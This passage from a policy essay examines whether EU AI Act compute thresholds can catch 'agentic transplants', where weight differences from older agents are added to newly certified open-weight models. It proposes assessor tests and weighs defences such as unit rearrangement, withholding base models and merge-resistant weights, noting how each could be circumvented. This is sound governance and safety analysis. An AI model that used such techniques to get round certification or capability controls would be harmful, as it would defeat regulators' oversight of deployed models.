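The last calculation assumes a donor of the same size, trained on the same amount of text. It has some basis in the guidelines' paragraph on models made by combining existing weights, which says to include the compute that trained those weights. But that paragraph explains "cumulative" compute, which the guidelines use only for models with systemic risk and for deciding whether a model is one of them. The Act presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, about 14 times what this model used. For other models, the guidelines count only compute that contributes directly to updating the model's parameters. A lawyer could argue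 either way about whether the donor's fine-tuning did that.

Counting the donor's pretraining would also be odd, because the subtraction removes the pretrained weights. If the donor and recipient share a lineage, some of the same pretraining would count toward both the original model and the modification. Counting only the donor's agentic fine-tuning seems more reasonable, and it leaves the transplant far below the one-third threshold, which is 5 trillion tokens for a model of this size. The 500 billion tokens that Singhal and colleagues used for mid-training would be only a tenth of that.

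The amount of compute that must be counted also depends on the method of transfer. Even under the cumulative measure, the guidelines exclude the compute that trained a teacher model used in distillation. Someone who used the old agent as a teacher could therefore leave out its training compute, while someone who added its weight difference might have to include it, even if the two resulting agents behaved the same.

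More fundamentally, compute is a poor measure of a transplant because an agentic transplant could change a model's capabilities significantly with almost no computation. The Commission justifies its threshold by saying that modifications typically involve training on additional data, and that training above the threshold should change a model significantly. It doesn't follow that a modification using less compute leaves the model much the same. An official could argue that a transplant below the threshold still meets the basic test.

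The European Commission seems unlikely to read the rule this way. Its *General FAQ* states that developers who modify a model become providers only in exceptional circumstances, specifically when they use more than a third of the original model's compute. The FAQ presents this as a way to let most developers build on existing models without extra duties. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation.

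Neither the Act nor the guidelines settle who is responsible for modifications below the threshold, according to *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Orrick. With transplants, the question could involve three people: one who publishes an agentic difference, another who adds it to a certified release, and a third who runs the result.

Exceeding the threshold wouldn't necessarily lead to a test for agency either. A new provider has to document only the modification and its training data, unless the model also has systemic risk. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026. That update gives 2026 dates for guidelines on general-purpose models but doesn't mention the one-third rule, so anyone relying on the rule should check for a revised version.

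Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest judging modified models by their behaviour instead, though their study doesn't represent the Commission's position. An assessor could compare the modified model's capabilities, or its answers to individual questions, with the original's. These comparisons would detect a successful agentic transplant if the tests included long tasks with tools. Because extensive testing is expensive, the study also considers cheaper proxies, such as the amount of computation or data. Someone would first have to show that these proxies predict changes in behaviour, and the amount of computation wouldn't predict them for transplants.

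### What an assessor could do

The most direct precaution is to try transplants before approving a release. An assessor could do this in four steps:

1. Collect public agents whose starting checkpoints are also public and whose matrices fit the release, and subtract to get their weight differences.
2. Add each difference to the release at several values of λ.
3. Test the results on long tasks in each donor's own harness, and test the untouched release in the harness and prompt format that suit it best.
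4. Fine-tune the release as an agent with a fixed budget, such as 100 GPU-hours, and give it the same tests.

Testing the untouched release measures how much agency a user can get without changing any weights. Judging by Qin and colleagues' results with base models, some releases might fail at this stage. Testing the fine-tuned version shows what a determined user could achieve without transplanting an old weight difference. If it outperforms every transplant, transplants give the assessor little more to worry about.

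Twenty differences at five values of λ would make 100 models, and running a 500-task benchmark on each would take 50,000 attempts. A short screening test could rule out most combinations, but it would have to involve several steps and some failed tool calls.

Passing the test would mean only that the differences in the collection didn't work with the assessor's settings. Companies and individuals may have private differences, and someone could publish a better one the day after approval. An assessor could repeat the test as new agents appear, but once the weights are public, withdrawing a certificate doesn't remove the copies people already have.

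A developer could also withhold the pretrained base model and publish only the finished assistant, as Microsoft did with Phi-4. This would remove the recipient on which transplants have worked best and prevent outsiders from isolating the release's own post-training and moving it elsewhere. But the protection is limited, because outsiders could still compute an old agentic difference from the old base and old agent and add it to the new assistant. They could also fine-tune the assistant. Researchers would also lose a model they need for studying questions like these.

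Another option is to publish weights that are hard to merge. A developer can rearrange a network without changing what it computes, as in the earlier example with two swapped hidden units. Making such changes throughout a large model could cause old weight differences to fail even on a minor update. A developer might also try to train a model so that adding outside weights damages it.

Rearranging a model's units blocks transplants only while nobody can work out the new order. The units of a minor update to a public model should be easier to match than those of a separately trained network, because they still closely resemble the old ones. Weights trained to resist merging would have to keep resisting at smaller values of λ, under partial transplants and after further fine-tuning, and a developer's claim that they do would need independent testing. Neither approach prevents someone from training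 a new adapter on the published weights, because training works with whatever arrangement it starts from.

These defences would also stop legitimate users, such as a company with many adapters for its customers, from copying their adapters to each update. Retraining 2,000 adapters would take 8,000 GPU-hours per release, at *ReLoRA*'s estimate of four GPU-hours each. A developer would have to weigh this retraining against the benefit of a defence that mainly stops people who are unable or unwilling to do any training.

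Keeping the weights private would be more effective, since plain addition requires access to them. If the developer sells fine-tuning through a web service, it can also control what customers train. But this gives up the benefits of open weights, and the certificate would cover a service rather than a model that anyone can change.

### How much transplants add to the problem

Transplants could make approval of one release a very poor guide to the models people actually run. One team could train an agent and publish the difference between its weights and the base model's, and thousands of people with no training data could add that difference to a certified release within minutes. If the next few releases were minor updates, the same file might work on all of them. Adding it would take almost no computation, so a rule based on compute wouldn't detect these transplants.

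There are also good reasons to think transplants matter little. Anyone with the weights and some task records can fine-tune an agent, perhaps for less than $100 in compute. An agent trained this way fits the new release and can include better training than the old agent had. Simply adding the old fine-tuning's weight changes to the new model stops working when a developer starts again from random weights or changes the architecture, and an old agent may perform worse than a newer base model in a good harness. On this view, certifying an open-weight model already provides little assurance about modified versions, and transplants only make one kind of modification faster.

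The second argument is stronger for simple agents, because they are cheap to retrain whether or not transplants work. It is weaker for skills that took a long reinforcement learning run with private tools and tasks. Outsiders might be unable to afford to repeat that training, but a published difference would let them copy much of the result to a closely related release. They could also run the old agent, so the transplant increases the risk only if the new model makes that agent more capable. Lin and colleagues' results for maths suggest that most of a transplant's gain comes from the donor's training and less from the new base.

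Testing a minor update with known differences would be most useful for assessing the period just after its release, when old differences are most likely to fit and few people have had time to train new ones. For any longer period, the budgeted fine-tuning test is more informative, because it measures what people can do with the release even if every old difference fails. A certificate could report that result, such as how well the model performed as an agent after 100 GPU-hours of training, instead of declaring the model a tool.
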